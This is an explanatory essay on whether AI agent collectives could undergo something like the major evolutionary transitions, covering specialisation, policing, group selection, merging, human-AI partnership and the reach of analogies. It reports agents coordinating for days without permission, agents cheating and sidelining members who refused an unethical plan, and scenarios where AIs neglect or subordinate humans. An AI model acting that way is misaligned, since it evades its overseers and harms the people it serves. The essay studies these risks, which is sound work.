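Millidge expects extreme specialisation if minds merge. A liver cell can specialise because other cells meet its remaining needs, whereas a bacterium has to do everything for itself. The agents in today's teams do different jobs, but they usually differ only in their instructions, tools and permissions, so an owner can turn a bookkeeping agent into a programming agent in seconds.

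Developers have concentrated on general models partly because one large general model tends to outperform several small specialised ones for the same training budget. A collective without permanent specialists may be less efficient, but it is easier to repair, because any copy can take over from one that fails. Its members can also survive without the group, so they aren't bound to it by dependence as cells are to a body.

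Permissions can create a different kind of dependence. If only one agent in a company can approve payments, all the others rely on it, and the company may stop working if that agent fails. People design this dependence and can remove it by giving a second agent the same permission, whereas a liver cell can't regain the ability to live on its own.

The AI counterpart of policing is any arrangement that detects an agent breaking the rules and stops it. Companies can do some of this, because whoever runs the computers can shut an agent down or cancel its passwords. It isn't reliable, as OpenAI found when its agents coordinated for days without permission.

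Agents have been worse at policing one another. At the simulated mathematics conference, honest agents couldn't punish the cheats. In the organisations that Shen and colleagues simulated, the group even sidelined members who refused to join an unethical plan. A network that can't police itself may still grow quickly, but a single successful trick can spread through it as fast as agents can send messages.

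### Selection between whole collectives

Like Branwen, Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, notes that businesses vary and compete but "do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense" (*Autogenic transitions in individuality*, 2026). He thinks AI could change this. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions became part of an AI system, the company's owners could copy that system into a new company that resembled the old one.

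Breeders have a formula for how much difference this makes. If the parents exceed the average by *S* and their offspring inherit a share *h*² of that lead, the next generation improves by

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

Suppose the firms that found daughter companies score 10 points above average on some measure of coordination. If the daughters keep a tenth of that lead, because the founders' habits are hard to pass on, the next generation's average will be 1 point higher. If AI lets them keep nine-tenths, it will be 9 points higher. This example quantifies Patel's and Branwen's point about copying good companies.

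No known population of AI-run companies founds daughter companies in this way today. The agent market at Harvard and MIT selected between the members of a group, not between groups. Without selection between groups, only designers can make them well coordinated. Designers may be faster than selection because they can learn from one failure without waiting for many companies to go bankrupt, but they can also pursue the wrong goal.

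Strong selection wouldn't necessarily produce one giant winner either. Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain diverse. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain more from evolving ways to beat it. Similarly, a dominant agent company would give hackers, competitors and regulators more reason to study its weaknesses. It would also have to be stronger than all its rivals combined, which is much harder than being stronger than any one of them. However, Millidge accepts that AIs might end up in a single super-mind, because once one existed, the change might be irreversible.

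Rainey adds that if AI-run businesses competed and multiplied, they would tend to hire, train and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. Working conditions would not necessarily improve as the businesses became better adapted.

### What engineers can do that evolution can't

AI agents lack several of the conditions that held groups of cells and insects together, but their owners have tools that had no equivalent in biological evolution. For example, they can copy an agent mid-task with everything it knows at that moment, whereas a newborn animal inherits its parents' genes but not their memories.

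Owners can also retrain their agents, whereas a body can't rewrite the genes in all its cells when one cell develops a better way to digest fat. A developer can put an improvement into the model and update 10,000 agents overnight, but if the update is faulty, all 10,000 can go wrong at once. A company with 10,000 human employees changes more slowly, which gives people time to notice a mistake.

Millidge expects AIs to inspect one another by reading source code and internal states, perhaps well enough to make deception impossible. Researchers are still working towards reading models' internal states this well. Even ordinary records take effort to check, and METR did not analyse those of the July incident until weeks after the attack. Inspection could eventually make AI groups easier to police than insect colonies, but somebody has to pay for it and act on the results in time.

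Merging is the most unusual possibility, though developers can already combine the weights of some models. Millidge thinks an AI would refuse to join a super-mind whose goals it didn't share, so he expects super-minds to need values with wide appeal. A reader of the talk objected that the two could bargain even if their goals differ. Suppose a super-mind has 99 units of resources and a newcomer has 1, and merging would save enough on conflict and duplicated work to bring the total to 110. If the merged mind gives 99% of its effort to the super-mind's goal and 1% to the newcomer's, the super-mind's goal gets 108.9 units instead of 99, and the newcomer's gets 1.1 instead of 1. Both gain without sharing any values, but only if each can check that the merged mind follows the agreement.

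All these tools favour version A because they belong to whoever controls the model and the computers. A network of agents with different owners can't retrain or inspect all its members unless the owners agree.

### When the whole controls its parts

Some researchers use the major transitions as a guide to building AI. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that AI is running short of new data to learn from and that groups of interacting agents could produce more. In their account, rivalry pushes agents to try new things, relationships let them learn from one another, and a larger whole organises both.

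The whole does this by controlling the conditions around its parts. For example, cells in an animal build a supporting mesh around themselves, which helps the tissue suppress harmful mutations and remove damaged cells.

Such control can free a group from a bad habit that no member can break alone. Suppose ten agents each earn 2 points by working separately. If all ten switch to a shared method, they earn 5 each, but an agent earns nothing if it switches and any other doesn't. If an agent thinks each of the other nine will independently switch with 90% probability, the chance that all nine switch is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Switching is then worth about 1.9 points on average, less than the 2 it already earns, so it stays with the old method. If one signal makes all ten switch together, they each gain 3 points. An owner can send that signal as an instruction, but a network without an owner has to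 develop a signal that every agent trusts.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also point out that intelligent parts are more useful, but simpler parts are easier to control. In biological transitions, the parts have repeatedly become simpler. Mitochondria rely on genes in the cell's nucleus, and the castes of social insects have smaller brains. A tightly controlled whole may therefore produce fewer new ideas. A company of AI agents that kept them on narrow, predictable tasks might coordinate them well but still lose to a less tightly controlled rival that invented a better product.

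Engineers haven't found an easy way around this. One approach trains a controller to choose between lower-level programs, but the controller can't learn to use the programs well until they are competent, and the programs can't become useful until the controller gives them suitable work. Teams whose designers aligned their incentives by hand also tended to cope badly with new situations. This assessment predates the large agent systems of 2025 and 2026, which avoid part of the problem because they start with capable general models.

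Human culture may be an exception to the trend towards simpler parts. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think language allowed groups to coordinate without turning people into specialised cells. People move between overlapping groups and still think for themselves, and no separate human superorganisms have formed. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reaches the compatible conclusion that human societies may have gone through major transitions, but not the kind that creates a new evolutionary individual.

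### Humans and AI as partners

Copies of one model are more like the cells of an animal than like partners of different kinds. Humans and AI would be closer to the two microbes that merged into the first cell with a nucleus. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that such a merger was possible if children inherited the interactions between humans and AI that affect survival and reproduction. Society could arrange this by copying the algorithms on the parents' devices to each child's device.

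Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg took the idea further in a 2025 opinion piece, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Bownds (2025) quotes its opening argument in a blog post of the same title. Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system that is spread across the world, "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It advises people, mediates between them and learns from them, while they come to depend on it. As people and the system become more dependent on each other, selection could begin to act on human–AI combinations instead of on humans alone.

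*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists several early signs: AI already affects whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they have access to; people train AI, and it changes their behaviour in return; and many people rely on it to remember things and make decisions. In one possible future it describes, humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

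These signs are evidence of influence and dependence, but farming and writing have also changed who prospers without becoming part of an organism. Rainey's 2026 paper makes the missing step clearer by separating three routes:

| Route | How the AI changes | Do human and AI reproduce as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Developers retrain and update it | No |
| Replicating AI | It copies itself, varies and evolves | Possibly, if it becomes tied to human partners |
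| Inherited AI | Children receive versions of their parents' AI | Yes, if a stable rule ensures it |

Today's language models broadly fit the persistent AI route, which Rainey describes as "persistence without descent". He concludes that such systems remain largely outside full evolutionary individuality, although they can change which humans do well. The globally embedded AI of the 2025 paper also had no offspring, so it is an incomplete case by his later standard. He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for such individuality and notes that parents already pass devices, accounts and settings to their children.

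Timing is a problem for that route too. Human generations take around 25 years, while developers now replace their leading models within months, so a child who inherited a parent's AI would probably replace it many times before having children. For selection to act on such pairs, something such as a family's stored records or a set of preferences would have to survive those replacements and affect how many children people had. Selection would also be far too slow to determine which companies win in the next few decades.

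Even a successful merger wouldn't necessarily create a shared mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) replies to Rainey and Hochberg that selection can act on a group that doesn't think as one. A navigation app may be indispensable to a driver and still be a tool. Shi argues that stronger integration would require human and AI to maintain shared memories of events, use them across different kinds of thinking and correct them together. He distinguishes five levels of integration, starting with simple tool use, and judges that nobody has established the highest. His criterion for integration is a theoretical choice, and other accounts of the mind use different ones. But the distinction is a reason not to infer version C from mutual dependence alone.

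### Would the stronger partner keep the weaker one?

Partners that merge needn't end up equal. In the first cell with a nucleus, one partner came to control the cell and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, "relegated to an essential but subordinate role", and that having created the AI wouldn't protect them. But Hochberg says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's release that such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening, because in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the result was a more stable form of life.

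Two people with experience of AI safety and public policy debated this in a published conversation. The more optimistic one argued that a larger agent can absorb a smaller one while the smaller one keeps some agency. This speaker proposed starting with existing communities and giving each an AI with limited powers that serves only that community. Communities would learn to govern these systems before building stronger ones, and larger groups would then settle disputes between communities.

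The sceptic thought that competition would undermine this arrangement, because AIs that spent nothing on looking after people would gradually gain an advantage over those that did. A rule that every powerful AI must support 100,000 people wouldn't help much, since the winners would find the way to comply that used the fewest resources.

How quickly this happens depends on how much caring for people slows a group's growth. If two groups of AIs start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9% because it looks after people, the first will be only about 2.5 times as large after a century. The gap would widen much faster if care slowed growth more, or if growth were faster overall. The optimist accepted that groups that neglected people could win if nobody could punish them, and both wanted a stable authority that would prevent the worst behaviour but otherwise allow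 freedom.

The optimist and the sceptic disagreed about whether competitors would accept limits. The optimist cited the phase-out of Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase it out before substitutes were ready for large-scale use. The sceptic answered that Freon was worth far less than AI, and that AI with fewer limits would earn more. Neither had evidence about systems as powerful as those they were discussing.

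Most complex cells depend on mitochondria for energy, but a few parasites have lost theirs. By analogy, people would be safest in a partnership with AI while they supplied something it couldn't replace cheaply. Legal ownership, physical work and customers' trust may qualify today, but agents could learn to do without some of these. The analogy doesn't extend to rules that protect people regardless of their usefulness, because cells have no equivalent.

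### A city instead of a body

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also start from the major transitions, but they conclude that intelligence will grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind". They expect billions of people and even more AI agents to work in changing combinations.

Some organisations were more capable than their members long before AI. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. AI agents could go further by copying themselves when a problem gets too hard, giving the copies different tasks and combining the results. A copy that got stuck could start a smaller group of its own, which would disappear once it had solved its part.

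They also find something like a society inside a single model. In earlier work, members of the team reported that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates in which different perspectives question and check one another, and that strengthening these debates improved accuracy. This is evidence that argument helps with difficult problems, but not that a billion agents would argue productively. A single model that can debate with itself may also need a team less.

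Evans and colleagues want to govern agents through institutions instead of correcting each one separately. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a juror should do, whoever fills the role. AI systems could also check one another. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software. But a courtroom also relies on the judge and the lawyers being different people. If copies of one model filled every role, they might all miss the same errors, and the trial would offer less protection than it seemed to.

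A city is a better analogy for today's agents than a body in several respects. Residents have their own goals, belong to several groups at once and can leave. They coordinate through laws, prices and shared services, and the analogy doesn't require the city to reproduce. It is weaker on ownership, because a city doesn't own its residents, whereas a company can own or rent every agent in its collective and switch them all off.

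A city also provides roads, courts and customers for the companies in it, which compete with one another and not with the city. If agent networks develop like cities, firms may do business in them rather than be replaced by them. Version B would still be possible, because agents could trade in such a network without managers, but somebody would have to provide and enforce its rules.

### What an analogy can establish

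An argument by analogy infers that two things that are alike in some respects are alike in another. This is reasonable when the known similarities help produce the inferred one. Whales and submarines both need to move through water with little resistance, so an engineer may learn something about hulls from a whale. That shared need is no reason to expect submarines to have unrelated whale traits, such as producing milk.

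Cells and AI copies both form groups of near-identical units, which suggests that the copies might cooperate as cells do. Cells cooperate partly because helping a clone spreads the helper's own genes. Copies of a model don't spread in that way, so anyone who expects them to cooperate has to name a different cause, such as training on team scores or a shared instruction. Researchers could test the effect of team scores by training one set of copies on individual scores and another on team scores, then measuring how often each set helps when helping leaves the helper worse off. If the team-scored set helped more, the experiment would be evidence that team scores increase cooperation, while the comparison with cells would only have suggested what to test.

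Writers can also choose the analogy that suits them. Millidge and Evans and colleagues both appeal to the major transitions in evolution, but Millidge considers merged super-minds, while Evans and colleagues predict something like a city. An analogy with slime moulds would suggest temporary groups, one with plankton would suggest lasting diversity, and one with mitochondria would suggest unequal partners. These other cases are just as relevant unless the writer explains why the chosen one has the same causes as the AI system in question.

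*Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests a more careful comparison, which places natural, artificial and hybrid systems in a space according to their properties instead of sorting them into categories. Large regions of this space are empty, which the paper attributes to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current designs. The absence of a planet-wide mind could have any of these causes, so it doesn't show that such a mind is impossible or that one will appear once communication is fast enough.

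Analogies are most useful when they raise questions we can answer. The comparison with cancer, for example, raises the question of whether an agent can multiply in a way that harms its group. A company can investigate this now by listing which of its agents have permission to start others, who pays for the computing they use, and who would notice if the number of agents began to rise.
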